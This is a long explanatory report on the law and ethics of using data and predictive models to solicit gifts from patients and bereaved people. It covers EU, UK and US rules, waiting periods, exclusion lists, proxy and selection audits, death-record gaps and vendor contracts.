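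The GDPR gives less protection to the fact of a bereavement than to health data. It doesn't cover information about the dead, and although "her husband died in May" is also information about a living woman, it isn't obviously about her health. A charity might rely on its "legitimate interests", which the GDPR accepts as a possible basis for direct marketing. It would have to weigh them against the woman's interests and what she could reasonably expect, and stop if she objected. If software then infers that she is depressed, the stricter rules for health data apply, even if the inference is wrong.

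The Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks, from choosing adverts by profiling people with health data or other sensitive data, even with the person's consent. It doesn't apply to letters or emails, and the smallest platforms are exempt. It is uncertain how far the ban covers systems that learn from clicks alone. A platform that shows diet adverts to a woman with anorexia may have no record of her illness. In 2022 the Court of Justice interpreted sensitive data broadly to include facts an organisation can infer indirectly, which helps the woman's case. The platform would answer that it had predicted a click without inferring anything about her health.

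The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices fits the exploitation of grief much better than the AI Act does. A court deciding whether a seller has used undue influence must consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". A company that sells expensive memorials to people it knows are newly bereaved could easily meet that description, with or without AI. But the law only protects consumers in dealings with traders. A charity can be a trader when it sells something, such as a plaque or a ticket, but a request for a pure gift probably isn't covered.

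The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill gaps in this law. Its review of existing rules and its 2025 consultation covered personalised advertising that exploits people's personal problems, money troubles or state of mind. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so nobody has to comply with the Act yet. A buyer signing a five-year contract for advertising software should still ask who would pay for any changes the Act might require.

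### Secret wealth screening in the UK

British regulators have fined charities for a practice that American hospitals treat as routine. In December 2016 Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, fined the animal charity RSPCA £25,000 and the British Heart Foundation £18,000. In April 2017 she fined 11 more charities a total of £138,000, including Cancer Research UK, Macmillan Cancer Support and Great Ormond Street Hospital Children's Charity.

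The charities had variously hired companies to rank their donors by wealth, tracked down contact details that donors had chosen not to give, and shared donors' records with other charities. Denham faulted them because donors had no idea this was happening and so could not object. She did not rule out wealth screening altogether. By that standard, an executive who visits a patient's bedside because of a wealth screen, and doesn't mention the screen, has a problem.

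The fines were small because Denham reduced them, not wanting to punish donors a second time by having their gifts spent on penalties. They are a poor guide to what a charity would pay today. The maximum has since risen from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

British charities also have to follow the Code of Fundraising Practice, whose current edition took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the code, fundraisers must not exploit a donor's vulnerable circumstances, or take a donation if they know, or have good reason to believe, that those circumstances prevent the person from making an informed decision. The previous edition specifically told fundraisers to consider whether someone was under stress after the death of a loved one. The Fundraising Regulator, which publishes the code, investigates complaints and names charities that break it, but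 it can't fine them.

The words "good reason to believe" matter for software because a charity's database may record a bereavement that a fundraiser knocking on a stranger's door might not know about. If the database contains the date a man's wife died, the charity can't claim it didn't know he was widowed, even if only an AI model ever processes that date.

### One bereavement list under three systems

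Suppose a heart charity that runs no hospital buys 10,000 names from a data broker. The broker has inferred from purchases and web searches that each person lost a partner in the past three months. A model then sends each person an appeal on the day it predicts they are most likely to give.

In the United States, HIPAA covers neither the charity nor the broker. The FTC usually can't act against the charity. It could investigate the broker, particularly if people hadn't agreed to the use of their data, but it would have to show substantial harm, and its first complaint against Kochava failed on that point. The charity's position is worse in Washington State if the broker relied on searches for grief counselling or visits to a hospice, because the broker would then probably need each person's signed authorization to sell the data. If the broker relied on obituaries, even Washington's law might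 allow the sale. In much of the country, the charity could probably send the letters lawfully.

The charity would face far more trouble in the EU, mostly because of the GDPR. A charity that gets people's data from someone else must tell them what kinds of data it holds and where the data came from, at the latest when it first writes to them. The appeal would therefore have to include something like "we bought your name from a company that believes your partner has recently died". If the charity is unwilling to print that sentence, it will struggle to argue that people would expect the letter. Regulators could also object to the broker's collection of the searches. The AI Act would be harder to use, given the Commission's view of grief and the small size of most gifts, unless the model led people to give more than they could afford.

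The UK has kept most of the GDPR, so the charity would have to provide the same explanation and pass the same test of what people expect. The AI Act doesn't apply to a purely British campaign, but the fundraising code does, and the purchased list is evidence that the charity knew about the bereavements. Sending the appeal by email would normally add another breach, because British law requires consent for such messages. Parliament created an exception for charities in 2025, but it doesn't cover the people on this list, because they gave their details to somebody else and not to the charity while supporting it or showing interest in its work.

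## Setting waiting periods and lists of people not to approach

HIPAA would let a hospital send a fundraising letter the day after a patient goes home. Lawmakers have set stricter rules for some others who approach injured or bereaved people, and a hospital can learn from those rules when it sets its own waiting period.

### Waiting periods in existing law

In 1990 Florida barred lawyers from soliciting accident victims or their relatives by mail until 30 days after the accident. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, wanted to protect people's privacy while they were grieving and to stop the letters from damaging the profession's reputation. Its evidence came from a two-year study, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995). Lawyers were sending 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, 40 percent of them to accident victims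 or their survivors. Of the people surveyed who had received direct mail from lawyers, 45 percent thought it was meant to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people". One man complained that a lawyer had written to his mother three days after his father's funeral.

Congress passed a similar rule for air crashes in 1996. After a ValuJet plane crashed in the Everglades, employees of one law firm handed out business cards in the hotel where relatives were staying, and before and after a memorial service at the crash site. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996* (1996) proposed a 30-day ban to protect families during "the period of immediate grieving". The committee cited the Florida case, but its own evidence was accounts of what had happened to families, not a survey. Congress extended the ban to 45 days in 2000, according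 to notes in the U.S. Code. Lawyers paid fines after two later crashes, so the law has had some effect, according to *The No Solicitation Rule in the Internet Age*, an article by Kreindler, a law firm that handles such cases.

A 45-day wait would not work for funeral homes, because families have to arrange a funeral within days. The FTC's Funeral Rule, in force since 1984, instead requires funeral homes to give itemised prices to anyone who asks in person. The FTC adopted the rule after a long investigation into how the industry treated grieving customers, who often had to buy without knowing what each item cost. Some states also forbid funeral directors to solicit a family after a death or when one is imminent.

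In January 2025, a week after wildfires broke out in Los Angeles, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued a three-month ban on unsolicited offers to buy property in the affected areas for less than it was worth. Newsom's evidence was anecdotal. *Governor Newsom issues order to protect fire victims* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes him as saying that some residents had received such offers "while their homes were burning".

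Newsom extended the three-month order to July, and the legislature then banned unsolicited offers at any price for homes in the area until 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*.

It is hard to tell how well the order worked. *SB 1090* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, quotes a supporter as saying that investors made about 49 percent of property purchases between February and July 2025, up from 10 percent in the same months of 2024. But the order still let owners look for a buyer themselves and allowed unsolicited offers at a fair price. The later bill would originally have banned offers from large investors for five years after a wildfire, but the version that became law in September 2026 dealt only with housing development in Altadena, according to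 GovBuddy's *SB 1090* (2026).

### The argument over Florida's rule

The Supreme Court upheld Florida's rule by five votes to four. Lawyers' advertising is commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. Florida therefore had to show that it had a substantial interest, and that the ban directly advanced that interest and was reasonably well tailored to it.

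Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, thought the state had done so. She reasoned that throwing the letter away wouldn't undo the harm, because receiving it so soon after an accident was itself an intrusion. A letter to the general public was different, in her view, because it didn't single out someone who was grieving. She also rejected the argument that Florida should have treated minor injuries differently from severe ones, because it was hard to imagine a workable rule that did. Lawyers could still advertise on television, on billboards and in the telephone directory, and nobody had identified anyone harmed by the 30-day ban.

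Justice Anthony Kennedy, for the four dissenters, replied that a letter's power to offend is no reason to ban it. He found the evidence poor because the Bar's 106-page summary of its study included none of the surveys, and only two pages summarised research on what Floridians thought of such letters. He also argued that the ban hurt the people who most needed a lawyer, such as those who didn't know they had a claim. Evidence could disappear within the 30 days, while insurers were free to offer victims a settlement. The air-crash bill partly addressed this last point by barring insurers and airlines' litigation representatives, as well as lawyers, from approaching families about a possible claim.

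Kennedy's argument about urgency has little force against a hospital's waiting period. An accident victim who hears from a lawyer too late may lose compensation, but a patient loses nothing she was owed if a fundraiser contacts her in June instead of April. A hospital can therefore wait longer than 30 days. Kennedy's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because nobody has measured how soon after an illness most patients can comfortably consider a request for money.

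### Why a law for charities would be harder to defend

A state that imposed a 30-day wait on hospital fundraisers would probably face a harder test than Florida did. In *Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Illinois village's rule that barred charities from asking for money door to door unless they spent at least 75 percent of their receipts on charitable purposes. The Court reasoned that a charity's request for money usually comes with information and opinions about its cause, so it isn't purely commercial speech. It also found that the village could have pursued its aims of preventing fraud and protecting residents' privacy with less restrictive rules.

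In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a state law that limited professional fundraisers' fees and required them to disclose certain information to donors. The Court applied the test for fully protected speech, which usually requires a state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Florida won by only one vote under the easier test.

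A state could argue that a month's delay for recent patients is reasonable, because the *Schaumburg* opinion repeats an older statement that general regulation is acceptable if it doesn't "unreasonably obstruct or delay the collection of funds". The result is hard to predict, partly because the Court never developed a coherent approach to charitable appeals, as *Making Sense of Schaumburg* (Inazu, 2009) argued. States can still sue fundraisers for fraud, but an honest letter isn't fraud even if the recipient is ill or grieving when it's sent.

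HHS could try to avoid the problem by changing the HIPAA rule to bar fundraisers from using recent dates of care. That would restrict the use of patient records instead of banning letters. But hospitals might still challenge it, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors.

These limits apply to governments, so a hospital can still write a waiting period into its own policy and its contracts with its foundation and software vendor. It should do this before a campaign starts, because a fundraiser who is behind on a target will easily find reasons to write before the period ends.

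### What waiting costs

Chuan and colleagues found that waiting another 30 days after a patient's first visit reduced the chance of a gift by 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points. With their average gift of $49.14, the cost for 10,000 letters is:

10,000 × 0.0025 = 25 fewer gifts, or about $1,200

10,000 × 0.0030 = 30 fewer gifts, or about $1,500

The cost is higher if the delay is counted from the patient's last visit before the letter, or if the hospital writes only to patients of the departments with the most serious cases. The last row of this table assumes that those patients' gifts are also about $49.

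| Letters delayed by 30 days | Fewer gifts per 10,000 letters | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, measured from first visit | 25–30 | $1,200–$1,500 |
| All patients, measured from last visit | 41–51 | $2,000–$2,500 |
| Oncology, cardiology and surgery patients | 74–78 | $3,600–$3,800 |

The last-visit estimates assume that only the most recent visit affects whether someone gives. All these figures are uncertain, and they can't be multiplied by 12 to get the loss from waiting a year. Only 0.83 percent of patients gave, so a drop of 0.25 points a month would eliminate all gifts after about three and a half months. At that average rate, losing every gift from 10,000 letters would mean losing 83 gifts, or about $4,100. The true loss could be higher if people who give once go on to give every year.

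A hospital can recover some of this money by mailing more often. Suppose it won't write to anyone within 60 days and sends letters every two months. Patients will wait between 60 and 120 days, or 90 on average. If it mails monthly instead, the average wait falls to 75 days, and patients still hear nothing before day 60.

These calculations don't settle the matter for large gifts. Losing one gift of $200,000, like Faga's, would cost as much as delaying roughly 1.5 million letters by a month. If visiting early raised the chance of such a gift by even half a percentage point, it would be worth $1,000 per patient. A hospital could test this by randomly choosing which patients to visit when their waiting period ends and which to visit a month later. It wouldn't need to test visits to people still in hospital, because they can't safely refuse, which rules out such visits however much they might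 raise.

### Choosing the length

The waiting period should start when treatment ends. In the hospital mailing study, 77 percent of patients returned between their first visit and the letter, so a period that started at the first visit could run out during chemotherapy. People whose treatment has no planned end should not receive targeted appeals unless they ask for them.

The table gives starting points for a hospital that has no waiting periods yet. They are judgements, since no study has tested them.

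| Event | When the period starts | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit for a minor condition | Latest visit | 30 days |
| Hospital stay, surgery or emergency visit | Discharge, or the end of rehabilitation if later | 60 days |
| Cancer treatment or another long course of care | Last treatment visit | 90 days |
| Baby in intensive care | The baby's discharge | 180 days |
| Death, including stillbirth | Date of death, for everyone in the household | 12 months |

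A hospital can use its own records to improve these numbers. If most cardiology patients who return as emergencies do so within 75 days of going home, a 60-day wait is too short for cardiology. Longer waits for the most serious departments will cost more per letter, as the mailing figures show, but those departments treat the patients who most need protection.

Every new event should start its own period, and the hospital should wait until the last one ends. For events on dates *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, with waiting periods *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on:

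*earliest contact date* = the latest of (*e*₁ + *w*₁), (*e*₂ + *w*₂), …

A man who goes home after surgery on 1 March could receive a letter on or after 30 April. If he goes to the emergency department on 20 April, that date moves to 19 June. If his wife dies in May, the date moves to the following May. As with opt-outs, the software has to check the date again just before it sends anything.

A relapse should also restart the period, but fundraising software can't detect one directly without using a diagnosis. It can instead treat any new oncology visit as a possible relapse. Some of those visits will be routine scans, and the hospital will wait three months longer than it needed to, but that is a much smaller mistake than asking a woman for money in the week she learns that her cancer has returned.

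The minimum wait will often become the actual wait. If willingness to give falls every week, software designed to maximise gifts will contact patients on the first day allowed. A hospital should therefore choose a date on which it would be comfortable writing to every patient in the group, including the sickest.

### Fixed rules, clinicians and distress models

O'Connor and Kennedy disagreed about whether a rule could sort people by how badly they had suffered. Kennedy pointed out that criminal law routinely distinguishes between degrees of injury. But courts have evidence and time to do this, while a hospital may have thousands of letters to send. Spending two minutes on each of 10,000 patients would take a clinician about 333 hours.

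A fixed waiting period delays letters to people who felt fine after a week and lets through letters to people who are still struggling after three months. However, it takes little work to apply and is easy to check, because it needs only a date and a department. A clinician can spot some patients who are still struggling but will miss others, and some doctors reasonably don't want any part in choosing whom to solicit.

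A model that predicts distress could consider every patient individually, but it would make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recent patients are in no state to receive an appeal. A model that correctly identifies 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would protect 800 people and miss 200. It would also flag 900 people who were fine, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

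The loss of privacy is a worse problem than the errors. To make these predictions, the model would probably need nurses' notes, messages or recordings of calls, most of which HIPAA doesn't let fundraisers use without permission. The hospital would then hold a list of 1,700 people it believed were distressed. The list could leak, and an employee could use it to pick out people who might find it hard to say no.

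The most sensible policy is a fixed minimum waiting period for everyone, which clinicians can extend but nobody can shorten. If a hospital still wants a distress model, it should run it on the clinical side, with patients' permission, and use it only to postpone contact. The fundraising office should receive only the later contact date, not the score.

### Whom to leave out

Some people should not be approached even after a waiting period. The table compares suggested exclusions with the groups that the hospital system in the mailing study left out of the data it gave the researchers. The hospital system also left out its own employees and people on its do-not-solicit list. Chuan and colleagues don't mention exclusions for bad outcomes, complaints or debts.

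| Group | Suggested exclusion | Left out of the study's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have died | Permanent, with 12 months for the household | Not stated |
| Patients with a poor outcome | 12 months, then review by someone outside fundraising | Not stated |
| Hospice patients and their families | During care, then 12 months after the death | Patients, yes |
| Psychiatric and addiction patients | No targeted appeals unless the patient asks | Behavioural health patients, yes |
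| People with an open complaint or lawsuit | Until it is resolved, plus 90 days | Not stated |
| People with an unpaid bill | Until they have paid or the hospital has cancelled the debt | Not stated, but Medicaid patients were |

The last two groups are easy to forget because the fundraising office may know nothing about them. A man who has complained that a surgeon injured him could take a "gift of gratitude" letter as an insult. Someone who owes the hospital $3,000 might think a donation would get her more time to pay. The complaints and billing offices can mark such people "do not contact" without giving a reason.

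The hospital should apply these exclusions before sharing a list outside the hospital. HHS intended outcome information to be used for this kind of screening, but state law may prevent a hospital from sharing it. According to Stanford University, California law bars the hospital from giving an outside fundraising organisation information about a patient's death or poor outcome without authorization. An outside vendor therefore can't do the screening in California.

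Patients should also be able to opt out before they receive the first letter. The Saskatchewan Health Authority's *Grateful Patient Program* lets them do this by telling the registration clerk when they are admitted. American hospitals could do the same at little cost. Some people will be too ill or worried to think about it, so silence at registration shouldn't count as permission to write early.

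### Patients who would like to give

Exclusions will sometimes stop a hospital from asking people who, like Faga, would gladly give. Some former psychiatric patients would like to support the unit that helped them, and may feel insulted if the hospital leaves them out when it writes to everyone else.

A hospital can meet most of this objection by limiting only unrequested approaches. It can still leave leaflets in reception and advertise to the whole town, which doesn't single out the sick. Kennedy objected that people who most needed a lawyer might never see such general advertising. Some willing donors will never see it, but missing a chance to give is less serious than missing a chance to claim compensation.

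The hospital then has to decide what counts as a request. Asking how to donate counts, but thanking a nurse does not. California's ban on unsolicited offers requires the buyer and seller to sign a statement that no such offer led to the sale. The statement is a useful record, but a buyer who has pressured someone into selling may be able to get a signature too. At a hospital, someone outside the fundraising team should confirm that the patient raised the subject first.

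People who donate during a waiting period may also change their minds. Kennedy suggested letting clients cancel contracts with lawyers as an alternative to banning the letters. The California bill gave homeowners four months to cancel a sale that broke the rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 851* (2025). A hospital could give these donors the same four months to cancel, and refund them without asking why.

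## Building and auditing the controls in an organisation that solicits

A hospital that has chosen its waiting periods still has to make sure that no message goes out before they end. It needs several controls between the patient's record and the outgoing message, because each one will miss some people who should not be contacted yet. The table lists eight in the order a hospital would normally build them.

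| Control | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the purpose | Staff reusing a model for a campaign nobody approved | A vague purpose such as "find grateful patients", which a model that finds frightened ones might also meet |
| Limit the input fields | Direct use of a diagnosis or a nurse's note | Other fields that carry the same information |
| Change what the model is rewarded for | High rankings for people who give but resent being asked | People who regret a gift and never complain |
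| Apply the suppression list after scoring | A high score overriding a waiting period | Anyone whose illness or loss is not in the records |
| Have a person approve sensitive contacts | Approaches that follow the rules but are plainly unkind | Cases that a hurried reviewer waves through |
| Limit wording and frequency | Letters that play on guilt, and repeated requests | Separate campaigns by offices that don't share a calendar |
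| Explain why the person got the message | Concealment | People who understand the explanation but are afraid to refuse |
| Offer an opt-out and a refund period | Further requests and lasting financial loss | People who are too ill or embarrassed to use them |

The model's stated purpose should include what it must not do, as in "Rank former patients by how likely they are to welcome our annual letter. Do not choose the date." In the UK, the Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* advises charities to assess the risks before using any AI tool, including a predictive one. They should then test it where it can't affect real donors and report the results to their trustees. The guidance also warns against leaving all knowledge of AI to one or two trustees, who would then be hard to challenge.

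HIPAA limits which patient fields a campaign may use and, within that limit, allows only those the campaign needs. Stanford University is similarly restrained with information that donors volunteer. If a donor mentions her own breast cancer, staff record her interest in supporting breast cancer work but not her illness. Someone reading the entry might still guess the diagnosis.

### Changing the reward

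A model trained only on gifts has no reason to avoid upsetting people. The hospital can give it one by subtracting the expected cost of a bad reaction:

*score* = P(gift) × *average gift* − P(complaint, opt-out or refund) × *cost*

In the invented example of the three departments, an oncology patient asked on day 30 had a 2.4 percent chance of giving $50, for a score of $1.20. If 2 percent of these patients complain or opt out, and the hospital treats each case as a $50 loss, the score falls to $0.20. A dermatology patient with a 0.6 percent chance of giving and a 0.1 percent chance of complaining scores $0.25, and now ranks higher.

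If the hospital had set the cost at $10, the oncology patient would have stayed well ahead, at $1.00 against $0.29. Someone senior should therefore choose that number and sign for it. The method also has a serious weakness, because patients who depend on the hospital may be the least willing to complain, so the penalty could be smallest for those who need it most. Fixing the mailing dates in advance is cruder, but it removes any gain from asking early, whether or not anyone complains.

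### From the score to the message

The suppression check, like the opt-out check, should come last, so that it also catches names a gift officer has added by hand. If the suppression list fails to load, the system should send nothing.

A person should approve visits, phone calls, requests for large sums, and any reply to someone who has mentioned an illness or a death. Someone from the patient-relations office could do this. The patient's own doctor is a poor choice, since many doctors don't want to help select which of their patients to solicit. The hospital can check whether the reviewer is reading the cases by including a few invented ones that should be refused.

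The Fundraising Regulator's *Donors in vulnerable circumstances* recommends a checklist called BRUCE for conversations. Fundraisers watch a person's *behaviour* for signs of trouble with *remembering*, *understanding*, *communicating* or *evaluating* the options. The guidance warns them not to assume that someone is vulnerable because of age or disability. A hospital could test an AI agent against the same list, but the list can't be used for letters, because nobody sees the person reading them.

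The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) sets some limits that an organisation could adopt. Charities must be able to justify how often they contact people, and may not ask for money more than three times in one phone call. Fundraisers on the street and the doorstep must be honest from the start that they intend to raise money. Thank-you visits like those at Sharp would probably not meet that standard if a hospital applied it at the bedside.

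The explanation in the letter can be one sentence, such as "We write to everyone who visited us last spring." It has to be true, so the hospital can't use that sentence if it used a model to pick the recipients.

A British charity that wants to let donors change their minds for four months should first put this in its policy and check that it has the power to make such refunds. Under the UK code, a charity must return a gift if it discovers that the donor couldn't make an informed decision at the time. Otherwise it may refund donations only under its own policies or in exceptional circumstances.

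### Why deleting a field is not enough

Facebook tried deleting fields on a large scale. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit over discrimination in housing adverts, it agreed to change the tool that finds people similar to those on an advertiser's list. For housing, job and credit adverts, the new version ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the old and new versions of Facebook's tool with lists of New York voters. When they uploaded a list containing only women, the old tool delivered their advert to an audience that was 96.1 percent women, compared with 91.2 percent for the new tool, which had no access to gender. The advert didn't particularly attract women, since the old tool delivered it to an audience of about 70 percent men when the list was half men. Sapiezynski and colleagues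 didn't think Facebook had broken its promise, because people's other activity revealed their gender.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of fields can also act as a proxy, and gives browsing history as an example. In a hospital, a patient's age, three short stays and a change of insurance might together reveal an illness that none would reveal alone. A reviewer who approves fields one at a time will miss this.

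### Testing for proxies

The usual test is to try to predict the deleted field from those that remain, an approach set out in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). A hospital could do it in four steps:

1. The privacy office marks which past patients were in a vulnerable period on a chosen date. The donor model never receives this mark.
2. Using half of those patients, the office trains a separate model to predict the mark from the donor model's input fields.
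3. It runs this test model on the other half and counts the mistakes.
4. It repeats the test without each field, then without groups of related fields, and finally with the donor score alone.

Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure here. Suppose the second half contains 20,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are in a vulnerable period. A test model that declared nobody vulnerable would be right 90 percent of the time and would have learned nothing. The balanced error rate avoids this by giving the two groups equal weight:

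*balanced error rate* = ½ × (share of vulnerable people missed + share of others wrongly flagged)

The model that flags nobody has a balanced error rate of 50 percent, the same as guessing. A model that misses 500 of the 2,000 vulnerable patients and wrongly flags 2,700 of the other 18,000 has a rate of ½ × (25% + 15%) = 20 percent. Although this second model is right only 84 percent of the time, its balanced error rate shows that the remaining fields contain a lot of information about who is vulnerable.

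An average can still hide a small group. If 40 patients in 40,000 visited a bereavement clinic, that clinic's name gives them away, but the balanced error rate will barely move. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking for the most revealing value of each field instead. The test flags a field if, at any of its values, the share of people who belong to the protected group reaches a threshold *T*:

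*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all patients. *B* is the strongest evidence the organisation will tolerate, measured as how many times more common a value is inside the group than outside it. If 10 percent of patients are vulnerable and the hospital sets *B* at 10, the threshold is about 53 percent. A visit count above eight would fail if 60 percent of the patients with that many visits were vulnerable.

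The threshold adjusts for rare events, which matters in a hospital. If one maternity patient in 200 has had a stillbirth, the same *B* gives a threshold of about 5 percent. A fixed threshold of 53 percent would probably never catch a field that pointed to those women.

Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, designed the method for credit decisions. The method examines one field at a time, so the hospital still needs the first test to find revealing combinations. Very small groups can also cross the threshold by chance, so a reviewer should check how many patients each result is based on. Sharma suggests adjusting a revealing field instead of deleting it, and found on artificial and public data that this could preserve some of the field's predictive value. A hospital could try a simple version by recording every visit count above three as "more than three".

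### Auditing who gets selected

The proxy test shows what a model could infer about people, but the hospital also needs to check whom the model selects. In this invented example, the model has scored 40,000 discharged patients and selected 2,000 for contact, and nobody has yet applied the suppression list.

| Group | Discharged patients | Selected for contact | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
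| In a vulnerable period | 4,000 (10%) | 500 (25%) | 12.5% |
| Everyone else | 36,000 (90%) | 1,500 (75%) | 4.2% |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5.0% |

Vulnerable people make up 10 percent of the patients and 25 percent of those selected, so the system selects them at 2.5 times their share, and a vulnerable patient is three times as likely to be selected as anyone else. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because a random draw of 2,000 patients would include about 200 vulnerable people and very rarely more than 240. Chance could explain the same percentage in a smaller programme. If five of 20 selected patients were vulnerable, a random draw would produce at least that many about once in 23 tries.

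The same figures show why a hospital should run both tests. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a high balanced error rate doesn't guarantee even selection. Anyone who used this contact list to guess who was vulnerable would miss 87.5 percent of the vulnerable patients and wrongly flag 4.2 percent of the others. Those two rates average to a balanced error rate of about 46 percent, which is close to guessing even though the list is badly skewed.

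The hospital should hold the mailing and take the 500 people off the list. It shouldn't replace them with the next 500 names, because the same model ranked those too, and many may be people whose waiting period ended yesterday. The privacy office can then rerun the selection without particular fields to see which ones raise the share of vulnerable people. Removing the visit count might reduce that share only from 25 to 22 percent, while removing visits, department and length of stay together might reduce it to 12. The office should also check earlier mailings, because if the model has been selecting people this way for a year, some vulnerable people may already have been sent letters.

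After the fix, the hospital should audit the list both before and after suppression. In the first audit, it should use the ratio to check whether the model still selects disproportionately many vulnerable people. The final list should contain none, whatever the ratio. A final list of 1,510 people that included ten in a vulnerable period would have an excellent ratio of 0.07, but those ten people would still get a letter they should not receive.

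The audit depends on knowing who is vulnerable, and the hospital's mark is only an estimate based on dates and departments. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that treating an estimated group evenly doesn't ensure even treatment of the real one. A woman whose husband is dying in another hospital has no mark on her record. The model could select people like her for letters more often, perhaps because they have cancelled several appointments, and the audit would still pass. The hospital could find some of these cases by phoning a small random sample of recipients some months after the letter and asking how it felt to receive it.

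### Who should hold the audit data

The privacy office should run the audit and keep the marks that show who is ill or grieving, because a fundraiser with a target to meet shouldn't have a list of 4,000 such people. The office also has less reason than fundraisers to want a good result. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for auditing and compliance, so the office can examine fields that fundraisers aren't allowed to see.

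Fundraisers need only the totals and an instruction to go ahead, change something or stop. Small totals can still reveal too much. If the office reports that the one person selected from the hospice list was vulnerable, anyone who has the list can identify her, so the office should combine small groups before reporting them.

The office should also agree how it will respond to the figures before it sees them. A hospital might, for example, investigate any ratio above 1.25 and stop the campaign at 2. These thresholds are judgements, but a manager who sets them after reading the results will be tempted to choose ones that let the mailing go out.

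### When a death doesn't reach the list

A suppression list can only stop letters to people who have been added to it. Suppose 600 former patients of a hospital die in a year and the hospital's records feed catches 97 percent of the deaths. The feed misses 18, so 18 households may still receive a letter addressed to someone who has died.

Delay makes this worse. If the feed takes 30 days to record a death, the list is missing about 48 of the 582 deaths the feed will eventually catch on any given day, and those 48 families are the most recently bereaved.

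A real hospital may do much worse than 97 percent. Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues (2024), in *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, followed 11,698 seriously ill patients of one California health system. They compared its records with the state's death file and found that it still listed 676 of the 3,596 patients who had died (19 percent) as alive, on average more than a year and a half after their deaths. At that rate, the invented hospital would miss about 113 deaths instead of 18.

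The researchers read the full records of 71 of these patients and found that the health system had sent them 106 letters after they died. Most were reminders about flu jabs, and 21 were about planning for future care. None was a request for money, but a fundraising office that relied on the same records would have made the same mistake. The study covered very ill patients at a single health system, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

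For 23 of the 71 patients, the death was already noted in the file, for example in a doctor's note or a summary from another hospital. Staff had made condolence calls to some families, but nobody had changed the patient's status. A hospital could catch perhaps a third of the missing deaths by giving every employee a simple way to report one. Returned post and calls from relatives should also update the list on the same day.

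Matching against a public death file helps with the rest, but names change and people misspell them. Sanz Vidorreta and colleagues required an almost perfect match, and one of the 677 patients they matched was still alive. Marking a living patient as dead could disrupt her care, so a strict rule makes sense for medical records. For fundraising, the hospital can use a much looser rule, because the worst result of a false match is that a living person doesn't get a letter. It should keep these loose matches only on the suppression list, never in the medical record.

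### Other failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An opt-out works in one channel only | The same person opts out twice | Create invented patients, opt each one out through a different channel, and see what still arrives |
| The suppression list is out of date | Letters reach people whom the hospital has just readmitted | Block any mailing that uses a list more than a day old |
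| The vendor retrains the model without notice | Scores change although the records haven't | Score the same 500 invented patients every week |
| Staff bonuses reward speed | Contacts bunch up on the first day after a waiting period | Read the bonus plans, and count contacts by days since the wait ended |

Opt-outs often fail because the database splits them into separate codes. Stanford University has one each for phone calls, post, email, invitations and solicitations. Someone who wants no contact needs all five, and an employee who misses one leaves that kind of contact allowed. A single "no contact" setting that overrides the others would be safer.

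Retraining is easy to overlook because nothing visible changes. If a vendor retrains every month, as GOBEL's patent allows, an audit done in January may describe a model that is no longer in use by March.

Bonuses can undermine the other controls. The Association of Fundraising Professionals' *AFP Code of Ethical Standards* (2023) allows bonuses but forbids basing them on a percentage of the money raised. A bonus for reaching 50 patients within a month of discharge would comply, so a hospital should rule out such bonuses itself. It could also make part of any bonus depend on a clean audit.

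### Buying from a vendor

Hospitals tend to check models they buy less carefully than models they build. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes a University of Minnesota study of 2,425 US hospitals, led by Paige Nong. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, and well-funded hospitals that built their own were the most likely to do both. The study covered models for patient care and administration. Donor models probably get less scrutiny, because hospitals don't expect fundraising letters to harm patients.

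The contract is the best time to fix this, because a vendor has more reason to agree before the sale than after it. A hospital should ask for these terms:

- A list of every input field and of exactly what the model predicts, with written notice before either changes.
- No retraining without notice, and the right to keep the old version until the new one has passed the audit.
- The right to test the model at any time with real or invented records, and to share the results with regulators and other hospitals.
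- A log for every person scored, showing the date, model version, inputs, score, suppression check, message and approver.
- A way for the privacy office to stop all messages within an hour without asking the vendor.
- The same duties for any subcontractor, including the company whose language model writes the messages.
- No payment based on a share of gifts or on how quickly the system contacts people.

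The hospital should keep the log for at least as long as a complaint might take to arrive. Stanford University keeps documents about fundraising, including opt-outs, for six years. Most of the log is patient information, so the hospital should hold it and give the vendor only what it needs to fix faults.

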